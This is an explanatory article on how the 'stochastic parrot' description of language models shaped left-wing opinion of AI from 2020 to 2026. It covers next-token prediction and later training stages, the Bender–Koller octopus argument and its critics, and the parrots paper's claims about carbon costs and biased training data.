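# How the "stochastic parrot" description of language models shaped left-wing opinion of AI, 2020 to 2026

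## Language models, the left, and four claims called "AI is hype"

"Stochastic parrot" is a metaphor for a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Emily M. Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell introduced it in a 2021 paper on the dangers of such programs. They meant a system that strings words together by probability "without any reference to meaning". ("Stochastic" means having a random element.) Over the following years, magazine writers, podcast hosts and social media users on the left took up the phrase, along with blunter ones such as "spicy autocomplete". Many of them concluded from it that a program that only guesses likely next words can do little of importance, so the excitement and alarm about AI must be hype. This popular version is the autocomplete view. People dispute how much of the left ever held it and whether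 it led progressives to neglect the risks of AI.

### How a language model produces text

A language model takes in and produces tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) illustrates this with the prompt "so long and thanks for". The example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To pick one, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.44 yields "all", one between 0.44 and 0.77 yields "the", and so on. If the draw yields "all", the software adds it to the prompt and runs the model again on the longer text, and now "the" has a probability of 0.77. This process repeats until the model produces a marker that ends the response.

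The probabilities come from training. Developers feed the model text, compare its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjust the model's internal numbers (its weights) to make that token more likely in that context. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the observed token. If the text continues with "all", and the model gave "all" a probability of 0.44, the error is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. An adjustment that raises the probability to 0.50 cuts the error to about 0.69, and since the probabilities must sum to 1, those of the other candidates fall by a total of 0.06. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens, in a stage called pretraining. Because the text is about the world, a model that gets better at predicting it learns much besides grammar, including both knowledge and stereotypes. To complete "The square root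 of 4 is", it needs some arithmetic. To complete "The professor said that", it may learn to write "he".

A model fresh from pretraining makes a poor assistant. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook describes an early GPT model that was asked to translate "The small dog" into French and answered "The small dog crossed the road", which plausibly continues the text but doesn't translate it. Developers therefore add three more stages of training. In instruction tuning, they train the model on large collections of instructions with suitable responses; the model still learns to predict tokens, but only the tokens of the response. In training from human preferences, people (or other models) compare two responses to the same prompt, and the training makes the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less probable. In the last stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers,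 the model writes out a whole attempt and a program checks the result. In one example from the textbook, the model has to find the total number of slices in two large pizzas of 16 slices each and two small ones of 8. An attempt that ends in 48 receives a reward, and the training makes similar attempts more probable, whether or not anyone had ever written those steps down.

That last stage is the clearest departure from imitation. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as a change of goal, from predicting the next token to maximising a cumulative value. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) gives a small demonstration. The researchers trained a model from scratch to work out whether a string of 50 zeros and ones contains an odd or an even number of ones. Its accuracy stayed around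 50%, no better than chance, throughout next-token training. Accuracy began to climb as soon as reinforcement learning started, and the model's answers grew longer as it did. This is a toy task, and the second stage built on the first, but the same network improved at the task only after the training goal changed.

The phrase "predicts the next word" accurately describes a current model's output step. Jurafsky and Martin write of answering questions and following instructions that "it's all just predicting tokens". They say the same of agents, which are models that can operate other software, because the available actions join the list of tokens that the model can produce. The phrase misleads when people take it for a full account of what developers trained the model to do. Kelsey Piper makes this complaint in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026).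 She typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, an old model with pretraining only, and got back a rambling sentence about an invented president who resigned under fire. She argues that current chatbots answer the question because of everything that developers do after pretraining. One reader replied under the article that every model at every stage remains a next-token predictor, that later training only shifts the probabilities, and that nearly all the information was already in the pretrained model.

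The reader is right about the mechanism, and probably right that most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining. GPT-2 is also weak evidence, as Piper partly concedes, because it is tiny by current standards as well as untuned. But the phrase "only shifts the probabilities" puts no limit on what the shift can achieve, since any change in what a model writes, even from gibberish to a correct proof, is a shift in the probabilities of tokens. Scott Alexander, in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), adds an analogy with evolution. Natural selection shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. Similarly, he argues, we can't infer what computation goes on inside a model from the pressure that shaped it. The analogy doesn't show what that computation is, so experiments are needed to find out.

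### Who counts as the left

"The left" here means academics, activists, magazines, unions, politicians and voters to the left of the political centre, mostly in the United States. These groups answer to different people, and their opinions of AI have differed enough that evidence about one group's views is poor evidence about another's.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill that would permanently ban the development of superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, an article for the socialist magazine Jacobin, Phillips (2026) defended this kind of alarm against the "many on the Left" who call it "criti-hype", meaning criticism that exaggerates the power of AI and so benefits the companies selling it.

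The AFL-CIO, the largest union federation in the United States, launched a "Workers First Initiative on AI" in October 2025, with principles for how employers and legislators should bring AI into workplaces. In the federation's *New Polling* (2026), more than 90% of working people favoured job and privacy protections from AI. However, the federation was polling on its own programme, and people can want protection from a technology without thinking it is intelligent. Arria (2026), in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*, reported that some union leaders who embrace AI were meeting resistance from rank-and-file members.

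Dan Kagan-Kans made the best-known version of the charge against the left in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* (2026), where he wrote that the left "as a movement" had largely refused to engage seriously with AI. But his examples came mainly from magazines, a podcast, social media and academics, and he added that left-of-centre politicians were doing better than the intellectuals. Piper writes that, in her experience, socialists mostly think AI is meaningless hype, except for those with data-analysis jobs. Her evidence is anecdotal, but it raises the possibility that people's jobs affect their opinion of AI as much as their politics do.

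### AI ethics and AI safety

Most of the arguments that reach these groups come from two overlapping research communities. One of them, AI ethics, is concerned with the harm that existing systems do and with who holds power over them. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), the field grew out of older work on the social effects of algorithms and gained momentum when deployed systems began to cause visible, documented harm. Its researchers work on fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability. The stochastic parrots paper comes from this community.

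AI safety took shape in the mid-2010s around alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. It grew out of writing by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky on existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Many people define the field by catastrophic risks alone. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) disputes this definition, arguing that no sharp boundary separates catastrophic risks from lesser ones.

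AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by keyword and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. They attribute part of the divide to a common argument in AI ethics that attention to speculative catastrophes takes money and talent away from people whom AI is already hurting. However, the sorting was coarse. Just over half of researchers with at least two papers had used both safety and ethics keywords, so researchers seem more divided in whom they write with than in what they write about.

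### Four claims under one word

*Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) defines "hype" as any claim about the performance or capability of AI that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. In ordinary arguments, people use the word much more loosely. Someone who calls AI hype may be making any of four claims, each of which can be true without the others.

| Claim | Content | Someone who could hold it alone |
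| --- | --- | --- |
| Meaning | Language models do not understand what their words mean. | A linguist who denies that a model understands French and happily uses it to translate |
| Capability | Language models cannot do, or will never do, work that needs reasoning or knowledge. | An engineer who expects this type of model to stall and has no quarrel with the companies or their products |
| Industry | The money and attention given to AI rest mainly on deception or a bubble. | An investor who relies on a model every day and sells her shares in its maker |
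| Harms | AI already does damage through bias, labour conditions, energy use and concentrated power. | A union organiser who thinks the software works all too well |

People's actual views are less tidy than this, but the claims can still be separated. Jurafsky and Martin warn that words like "understand" and "intend" imply something incorrect about a language model. In the same chapter, they write that language models have "completely revolutionized" coding. They therefore accept a version of the meaning claim but plainly reject the capability claim.

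On the autocomplete view, a language model cannot do the work because it does not understand. This assumes that the work requires understanding, which people who use the argument rarely defend. Kagan-Kans quotes a writer in The Nation who compared what AI "knows" to what a calculator knows about 2 plus 3, as a reason to expect little of it. But a calculator gets the sum right, whether or not it understands addition. Only tests can show whether language models get harder things right.

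People can make the capability claim without contempt for the technology. *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, a typology by a self-described sceptic, replies to the journalist Casey Newton, who had placed one wing of the sceptics in a camp that thinks AI "is fake and it sucks". One of its eight groups consists of cognitive scientists, including Melanie Mitchell and François Chollet, who doubted that language models reason or form abstractions well. According to the typology, many in that group thought human-level AI achievable by other means. Only the "neo-Luddite" commentators, such as Ed Zitron, come near Newton's description. Sceptics do hold a range of views, although the author is defending friends and such broad groups hide differences between individuals.

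The natural comparison for the industry claim is the dot-com crash, when share prices collapsed but the internet stayed. *What we're talking about when we talk about the AI bubble* (2026), a blog post, makes the same distinction between a stock bubble and a hype bubble. The stock-bubble thesis is that AI companies cannot become profitable enough to justify their spending on data centres before the bills fall due and the chips go out of date, "regardless of the future economic impact of AI". This argument could hold even if the capability claim were completely wrong. The security blogger MalwareTech takes a similar position in *Every Reason Why I Hate AI and You Should Too* (2025), where he calls a bubble certain but allows that the technology is neither useless nor at the end of its growth.

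The harms claim fits worst under the word "hype", and some of the people who press it hardest have said so. Blix and Glimmer, writing from the left in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, grant that there is plenty of exaggeration and scoff at talk of models that think or scheme. But they object that "hype" is basically a technical accusation that a tool cannot do what its seller promises, while most of the damage occurs whether or not it can. They compare AI to fast fashion and flat-pack furniture, which took over their markets by being cheap and good enough. An employer with a mediocre substitute for skilled workers can still use it to push down wages. And a facial recognition system that never misidentified anyone, they argue, would still serve a racist system of policing.

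## 2020: the argument that meaning cannot be learned from text alone

The best-known argument for the meaning claim is slightly older than the parrot metaphor. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on text has no way to learn what the text means. Emily Bender of the University of Washington and Alexander Koller of Saarland University, both computational linguists, were writing for colleagues who had begun to describe models such as GPT-2 and Google's BERT as "understanding" language. They called these descriptions "gross overclaims" if the word meant anything like human understanding. They did not object to the models as tools, and called what the models learn "very useful in applications".

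### Definitions and argument

Bender and Koller define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth or hands. People produce forms for a purpose, called the communicative intent, which may be to inform someone, to get them to do something, or just to be sociable. Meaning is the relation between form and communicative intent. Bender and Koller write it as M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M contains every pair (e, i) such that people can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. Understanding an expression means working out i from e.

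Conventional meaning sits between the two and stays constant across all the uses of an expression. "It's cold in here" always means, roughly, that the temperature around the speaker is low, but the speaker's intent may be to get someone to shut the window. The speaker picks an expression whose conventional meaning suits the intent, and the listener infers the intent from that meaning and whatever they know about the situation and the speaker. This can take a lot of work. In one of the paper's examples, "Never ask two China trips to the same party", the listener has to figure out that a "China trip" is a person who has recently been to China.

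Both intents and conventional meanings connect language to something outside it, though this can be a bank account or an imaginary world as well as a physical object. The argument then goes like this:

1. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language.
2. To learn a relation, a learner needs evidence about both of the things it relates.
3. A language model, as Bender and Koller define it, is a system whose only training task is to predict strings of text. All its evidence consists of forms.
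4. A language model therefore cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.
5. Useful replies in new situations depend on connecting words to the world, so a language model will fail "a sufficiently sensitive test".

The premise that a learner needs evidence about both sides is mostly implicit in the paper, and much of the later criticism concerns it. The argument has two conclusions. The first is that text cannot teach meaning, which is a claim in principle about what the training data contain. The second is a forecast that a language model will fail a test. The forecast needs the extra assumption that good performance requires meaning, so a person can accept the first conclusion and reject the second.

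Bender and Koller support their argument with research suggesting that children don't pick up a language just by hearing it. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Infants in English-speaking homes learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart after brief contact with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. This is decent evidence about children, but weaker evidence about a learner with a very different design and far more text. Television also pairs speech with pictures, so the children's failure can't be due to having nothing to connect the words to.

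### The octopus, the program code and the Thai library

The paper's main illustration is a story in which two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages by undersea telegraph cable. O, a hyper-intelligent deep-sea octopus, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen either island, but is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and over time learns to predict how B will answer A. One day O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts replying to A in B's place.

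At first this works, because most of what A and B send each other is small talk, which only has to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions for building one, and asks for suggestions. O doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but has noticed that those words appear in similar contexts to "mango" and "nail", and that B tended to answer messages about such things with "Cool idea, great job!" O sends that reply. A may well be satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into it. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. O cannot help, and would fail the Turing test (in which a machine has to pass for a person in a written conversation) if A survived long enough to notice.

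Bender and Koller prompted GPT-2 with A's plea, and it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" They then tried a longer prompt, in which a survivalist advises a man called Robinson, and printed the first five results. In one, the survivalist tells Robinson to punch the bear with a stick, run to the store, wait until the bear has gone, and then give her all the sticks. When they replaced the survivalist with Crocodile Dundee, his advice was "Just hug it and die." They also had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals" five times. It produced seven, six, ten and five, and once a story instead of a number. They wrote that this sum was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

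The octopus example tests resourcefulness as well as understanding of language, so the paper adds narrower examples. Suppose developers train a model on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and then ask it to run a program. The training data contains the code but doesn't show programs running or what they output for a given input. For this purpose, a program's meaning is the function from its inputs to its outputs, and nothing in the training data gives that function. In a similar example, a model learns from English text and unlabelled photographs, with nothing linking the two, and then has to answer how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that these tests are "ridiculous", but want the reader to notice what the training data lacks that makes them so.

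Bender later put the reader in the octopus's place in *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting* (2023), the slides for a lecture at a Toronto children's hospital. She asks whether you could learn Thai in the National Library of Thailand with unlimited time and food but nobody to talk to. Someone has removed every document that contains pictures or any language other than Thai. You could look for short sequences that recur often and guess that they have a grammatical function, or look for a book that is obviously a translation of one you know well. Bender answers that only strategies that bring in outside information would help.

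The library is a more persuasive example than the octopus because most readers can feel how stuck they would be. But part of that feeling comes from human limits, since nobody can keep track of how every Thai word is used with every other across a whole library. The plan of finding a familiar book in translation would also require you to match the patterns in an unknown script against a story you know. If this could work at all, the patterns must contain a lot of information about the story, and what you lack is a starting point.

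### How much of the world text contains

Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, developed this objection from the online discussion around the conference where Bender and Koller presented their paper. Suppose that O, still underwater, has worked out where every colour word falls on three scales, from "light" to "dark", "warm" to "cool" and "saturated" to "washed out", without knowing what any of those six words means. O then swims up to the island and asks A to show him examples of the six. After seeing them, he can use "lavender" correctly, though nobody has ever shown him anything lavender. Michael's answer is that O learned what "lavender" means "partly underwater, and partly on land".

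Bender partly agreed. In the discussion, as Michael quotes her, she wrote that because language is so structured, "as soon as you can get a toe hold somewhere" you can in principle get a long way. She didn't want to call this easy or say that such systems existed. On this view, the octopus may lack only a small but essential part of what he needs.

In the Java example, the text itself might provide some grounding, meaning a connection between words and what they stand for. Real collections of code contain unit tests, lines in which a programmer states what a piece of code should output for a given input. Bender and Koller acknowledge this but argue that a learner could use such tests only if its developers had equipped it to identify and interpret them, which would amount to giving it some grounding. Michael finds this reply weak, because the text after "assertEquals(f(x)," is usually the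 value of f for the input x. To predict that value well, a model has to work out what the function does, so nobody needs to tell it that the line is special. He seems right, at least for code.

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied the question mathematically. They imagined a learner that can check, any number of times, whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, which is roughly the information that unit tests provide. The learner succeeded if it could represent every expression in a way that always shows which expressions are equal.

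Whether the learner can succeed depends on the language. It can succeed if each expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as 2+6 is always 8 in arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds the first one equal to the given expression, then uses that string's position to represent the expression. Expressions with equal values therefore get the same representation.

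The method fails in some languages where values depend on context. In one example, each program in a family checks whether a number n is less than a secret number M, which may be infinite. A learner who has tried values of n up to 1,000 and always got the answer "true" cannot tell whether M is infinite or 1,001, although the two give different answers from n = 1,001 onwards. However many values the learner tries, some finite M will be too large for the learner to distinguish from infinity.

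Merrill and colleagues take this as support for Bender and Koller, though they say they have proved nothing about natural languages. The support is limited. Someone who could run the programs but not look up M would get the same string of "true" answers and be just as stuck, so the difficulty isn't specific to learning from text. The definition of success also allows no errors, a standard no speaker of English meets.

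Other results suggest that ordinary prose also contains traces of meaning. One sentence entails another when the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that one can recover entailments from a perfect model of which sentences occur together, provided that the writers followed certain principles of cooperative communication. They assumed, among other things, that people always avoid redundancy. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried a similar test on real models. It detected entailments well above chance across many datasets, but the signal ran in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction, apparently because people are more redundant than the theory allowed. So the models had learned something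 about entailment, but the explanation of how it gets into the text needed revision.

What people write depends on what they think and on what the world is like. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) compares learning meaning from text to working out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement, which don't contain gravity but were produced by it. Statisticians routinely infer hidden causes from observable effects, so the premise that a learner needs direct evidence about both sides of a relation is too strong. How much a particular learner can infer from a particular body of text is an empirical question.

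### What counts as meaning

Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford, objects to the definition instead. In *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning* (2022), he writes that "Meaning is not all or nothing" and proposes that a word's meaning is its network of connections to objects and other words. His example is the shehnai, an Indian wind instrument. Someone who has held one has a reasonable idea of what the word means, and would have a richer one after hearing it played. Someone who has only heard that it is like a traditional Indian oboe also has some idea. A person who has only read two sentences of a novel, in which shehnai players perform at the entrance to a house before a wedding, knows something about the word that the person who held the instrument may not. Manning concludes that, by this definition, language models undoubtedly learn meanings, though often very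 incomplete ones.

The obvious reply is that the novel reader already knows what a house is. Every word that explains "shehnai" to her eventually connects to something she has seen or done, while a text-only model has no such word in its network. Bender and Koller make this point with an older example from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in which a person who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a Chinese dictionary and finds that every definition leads only to more Chinese. Manning's example therefore shows that meaning comes in degrees when some words in the network are connected to experience. It doesn't resolve the dispute over whether a network with no such connections has a small degree of meaning or none.

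The two sides met in July 2022, when the organisers of a computational linguistics conference put Bender and Manning on a panel together. According to *You Are Not a Parrot*, Weil's (2023) profile of Bender for New York magazine, Bender said that children learn language in relationships with their caregivers, while Manning said that their learning is "self-supervised", like a language model's. Manning told Weil that the view that words get their meaning from things in the world is a "narrow position". Weil also attributes to him the view that a word's meaning is simply a description of the contexts in which it appears, but in his own essay Manning presents this as an assumption of modern text-processing research and proposes a wider definition. Weil notes that Manning, unlike Bender, has a financial stake in AI as a partner in a venture fund that invests in it, which is a fair reason to read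 him carefully but doesn't refute his argument.

Piantadosi and Hill go further than Manning and deny that most words get their meaning from reference, the link between a word and the thing it stands for. No object corresponds to "justice", and a "perpetual motion machine" cannot exist, yet both terms are meaningful. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" is hard to tie to particular objects. A country could make its stamps out of clear glass, or sell them entirely online, and we would still recognise them as stamps because we know how stamps relate to letters, payment and delivery. Piantadosi and Hill argue that such relations make up most of a word's meaning, a view philosophers call conceptual role theory. Text is full of these relations, so a model can learn them. They accept that the octopus is missing some of the meaning, such as what a coconut looks like, but think it has much of the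 rest.

These examples work well against the idea that meaning is a label on an object, but Bender and Koller's definition is broader. Lederman and Mahowald point out in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) that Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, and people can have intents about justice or impossible machines. So the harder question for Piantadosi and Hill is whether a model intends anything. Their answer, which was largely conjecture in 2022, is that a model's words arise from structured internal states, which gives the words a kind of intended content, and that large models "probably" do some implicit planning.

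Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, consider whether a model's words could refer to things through the history of their use. Suppose that Luke, who has never heard of the mathematician Peano, reads that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, and repeats it. Gödel proved it, so Luke's only real belief about Peano is wrong, but his statement is still about Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it would not be about anyone. Luke's word refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano, and a model's training text has that history too. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model belongs to the community in the right way. They also note that Bender and Koller ask a different question, whether a model can *learn* what words relate to. "Peano" in a chatbot's answer could refer to Peano even if the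 chatbot had learned nothing about him.

Part of this disagreement is about how to define "meaning". *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with the philosopher Gottlob Frege's distinction between reference and sense. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense. If meaning is only reference, a text-only model has none, but if meaning includes sense, the model may have some. Bender and Koller would answer that a definition of meaning must include what speakers are trying to convey, because language exists to convey it. In a 2022 survey described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of natural language processing researchers agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

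### What a good answer to the bear question would show

The paper's forecasts held up less well than its claim in principle. According to Michael, the blogger Gwern Branwen tried several of the paper's prompts on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, the same year the paper appeared. GPT-3 got the arithmetic right and, after some coaxing, produced reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. It had then been trained only to predict text, which made it about as pure a language model as one could find. Its answers showed within months that the paper was wrong to say no such model could do simple sums, and that GPT-2's silly answers reflected only the weakness of GPT-2.

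Michael was unimpressed by the bear advice. Branwen had worked on the prompt to get it, and GPT-3 might have been recalling official guidance for hikers, while the story is supposed to be about coping with something new. This objection is fair for a single answer, but it has less force against a model that also handles follow-up questions, odd materials and situations nobody has written about, which are the tests one would use to try to rule out recall.

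Suppose, then, that a text-only model reliably gives A advice that would help her. Bender and Koller wrote that a task like hers requires "the ability to map accurately between words and real-world entities", and they held that text alone cannot provide this ability. Both claims can't be true of such a model. If it learned some of the mapping from text, then the claim that this is impossible in principle is false. If the task never required the mapping, one can still say that the model doesn't understand, but its lack of understanding is then no reason to expect it to fail, and the autocomplete view depends on that inference.

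The paper contains an example of the second response. Some researchers had trained translation systems on separate collections of text in two languages, without any translated examples. Bender and Koller wrote that if such systems matched ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, and that a "perhaps surprising consequence" of their argument would then be that accurate translation does not require understanding. This position is consistent, but if the same reply can be given for each new task, no performance can count as evidence against the argument.

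Koller and Bender, who made the argument together, differ on whether any behaviour could count against it. In the online discussion that Michael records, Koller said that "unrestricted communication will eventually expose" a learner that has seen only form. This prediction has no deadline, and a sceptic can always propose another test, but repeated success should still make it less believable. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) cites a passed Turing test as evidence that models use language proficiently, and the octopus was supposed to fail a weak form of that test. Bender, by contrast, said in the same discussion that "The point isn't really whether O could fool A". In her 2023 slides, she wrote that when a model's output seems to make sense, "it's because we are making sense of it". That explanation fits a brilliant answer as well as a useless one, so no text a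 model produces could refute it, and it doesn't predict what models will be able to do.

Bender and Koller's original argument was easier to disprove because it made a claim about performance. They contrasted it with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows rules for manipulating symbols so well that outsiders take him for a speaker. Searle assumes perfect performance and denies that there is understanding behind it, whereas Bender and Koller denied that a learner with access only to form would perform that well. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) nevertheless treats the octopus test much like Searle's argument, as implying that a model's words lack meaning of their own even if they seem sensible in every situation. To get past this impasse, Piantadosi and Hill propose examining how a model's internal states relate to one another, and researchers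 have since run many experiments of this kind.

The argument also applies less fully to current chatbots than people often assume. Bender and Koller limited it to systems that learn only by predicting text, and allowed that a system could learn some aspects of meaning from other kinds of data. Current chatbots get such data from images and from training after pretraining, which includes the kind of checked results that the Java example left out. The 2020 argument, even if sound, is therefore not enough to show that these chatbots don't understand, though this doesn't prove that they do. Bender has kept to her conclusion, writing with Alex Hanna in 2025 that these systems have "neither understanding nor communicative intent" (quoted in *Large language models have learned to use language*).

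None of these objections applies to the part of the octopus story about A. She took "Cool idea, great job!" for a friend's opinion, and she would have trusted bad advice about the bear as readily as good advice. People read meaning into fluent text whether or not anyone meant anything by it, and Bender and her co-authors built on this observation in the parrots paper a year later.

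## 2021: what the stochastic parrots paper argued

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) asked whether language models can be too big. Models were growing quickly. Google's BERT, from 2019, had 340 million parameters (weights) and was trained on 16 gigabytes of text. Switch-C, which Google announced in early 2021, had 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 745 gigabytes. The paper argued that researchers were pursuing size without asking what harm it might do or who would be harmed.

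In *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, the slides for a later talk, Bender (2022) calls the paper a survey and position paper with "No new data analysis or experiments". Because it pools other people's findings, each part is about as strong as the research it cites. Five of the paper's seven authors worked at Google, which made some of them take their names off it in a dispute that ended in two dismissals. Margaret Mitchell signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

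### Environmental and financial cost

Bender and colleagues compared the carbon dioxide an average person is responsible for in a year, about 5 tonnes, with an estimated 284 tonnes from one procedure to train a translation model. They took the second figure from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019). The procedure was a neural architecture search, in which software tries out many designs for a model to find a better one. Training a single standard model of the same type emitted only 87 kilograms. Bender and colleagues did mention the search, but a reader who doesn't know what that is will think 284 tonnes is the emissions from training one model.

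Journalists had already made this mistake. Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation by Omission*, traced how the 284-tonne figure became a general claim that training an AI model emits as much as five cars do in their lifetimes. Nine of the 100 news articles they examined in 2025 still repeated a version of this claim.

The estimate was also much too high. Strubell and colleagues knew that Google's search had run for 979 million training steps. A full-size model needed 84 hours on eight graphics chips for every 300,000 steps, so they estimated that the search took 274,120 hours. At about 1.5 kilowatts, plus 58% for cooling and other overheads, it would have used 656,347 kilowatt-hours and emitted 284 tonnes at the average American rate. But Google had run the search on a small stand-in task and scaled up only the designs it found. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues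 (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, put the actual emissions at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower and less than the parrots paper's figure for an average person's emissions in a year. They calculated that the energy estimate was 18.7 times too high for an organisation with average equipment. Most of them worked for Google and had an interest in a low number, but they also had the records of the run, and Strubell advised them on the paper.

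The same correction contained better evidence for the general point. Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3, which Bender and colleagues had listed among the recent large models, emitted 552 tonnes, nearly twice the disputed figure. Emissions from the largest models have risen steeply since. Luccioni and colleagues cite Meta's report of 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives an estimate of 72,816 tonnes for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, while the research group Epoch AI puts it at about 154,000, assuming that all the power came from natural gas. These two estimates differ by a factor of two, so neither deserves much trust as an exact number, but both are hundreds of times the disputed figure. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) forecast the opposite, citing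 a 65-fold cut in emissions through better designs, chips and data centres, but the largest training runs grew faster than such savings.

The paper's other well-known figure is $150,000 of computing for an improvement of 0.1 BLEU, a score for how closely a machine translation matches human ones. The correction does not change this figure. Strubell and colleagues had based the price on the time the small model took, about 32,600 hours on Google's chips, and Patterson and colleagues' records of 200 chips running for 6.8 days give almost exactly the same total. However, $150,000 was the top of a range that started at $44,000, and it paid for a design that others could reuse. Google used the design to train a chatbot called Meena and, by Patterson and colleagues' estimate, avoided 48.5 tonnes of emissions, about 15 times what the search had produced.

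Bender and colleagues cared at least as much about who suffers the environmental harm as about how large it is. They asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, or the 800,000 Sudanese recently affected by floods, to suffer the environmental harm from ever larger English models when nobody was building such models for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. This argument holds as long as emissions are substantial, whether or not the figure of 284 tonnes is right. They also noted that running a model could eventually use much more energy than training it.

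Critics of this worry had a good reply at the time, but it no longer holds. Patterson and colleagues wrote that the "long-feared explosion of datacenter energy usage has not materialized", because the world's data centres used only 6% more energy than in 2010 for several times as much computing. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA), reports that data centres' electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, to 485 terawatt-hours, and by 50% in centres that specialise in AI. The agency expected 950 terawatt-hours by 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. By November 2026 its projection was roughly 1,000, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports the agency's emissions forecast.

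These totals include much computing unrelated to AI, and the IEA expects data centres to cause only about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions in 2035. It also found that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. A simple text query now typically uses less electricity than a television running for the same time, although tasks such as making video or operating other software can use hundreds or thousands of times more. The paper was right that AI's energy use would become a serious concern, but individuals have little reason to feel guilty about the energy used when they ask a chatbot a question.

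### Training data that nobody has read

Companies were collecting more web text than anyone could read. Bender and colleagues argued that even this much text did not represent everyone, because some groups lose out at every step. People in rich countries and young people are more likely to be online. Harassment drives others off the large sites, and in some cases Twitter suspended people who had received death threats but not the accounts that sent the threats. OpenAI collected GPT-2's training text by following links from Reddit, where 67% of American users in a 2016 survey were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Filtering then excludes more people's writing. The makers of one huge collection, which Google used to train Switch-C, removed every page that contained any of about 400 words, most of them about sex. This gets rid of pornography, but it also removes pages with words such as "twink",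 including some that LGBTQ people wrote for each other.

All this is good evidence that the text is unrepresentative, but weaker evidence for the paper's further claim that white supremacist and misogynistic views are more common in the data than in the population. To show that, someone would have to count how often those views appear, because young men on Reddit can link to pages written by anyone.

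The evidence of bias in the models was more direct. One group of researchers had found that BERT associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words. Another had shown that GPT-3 could produce abusive sentences from harmless prompts, and that GPT-2's training data contained 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from forums that Reddit had banned. Bender and colleagues warned that such tests would never find every bias. Software that scores text for toxicity makes mistakes, such as rating a sentence as more toxic because it names a marginalised group. Testers also look only for prejudices they already know about, which in this research were mostly those that American law recognises.

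These results come from models with little or no training on human preferences, so we can't use them to estimate how often a current chatbot writes something bigoted. The cause remains, though, because models still learn stereotypes from their training text.

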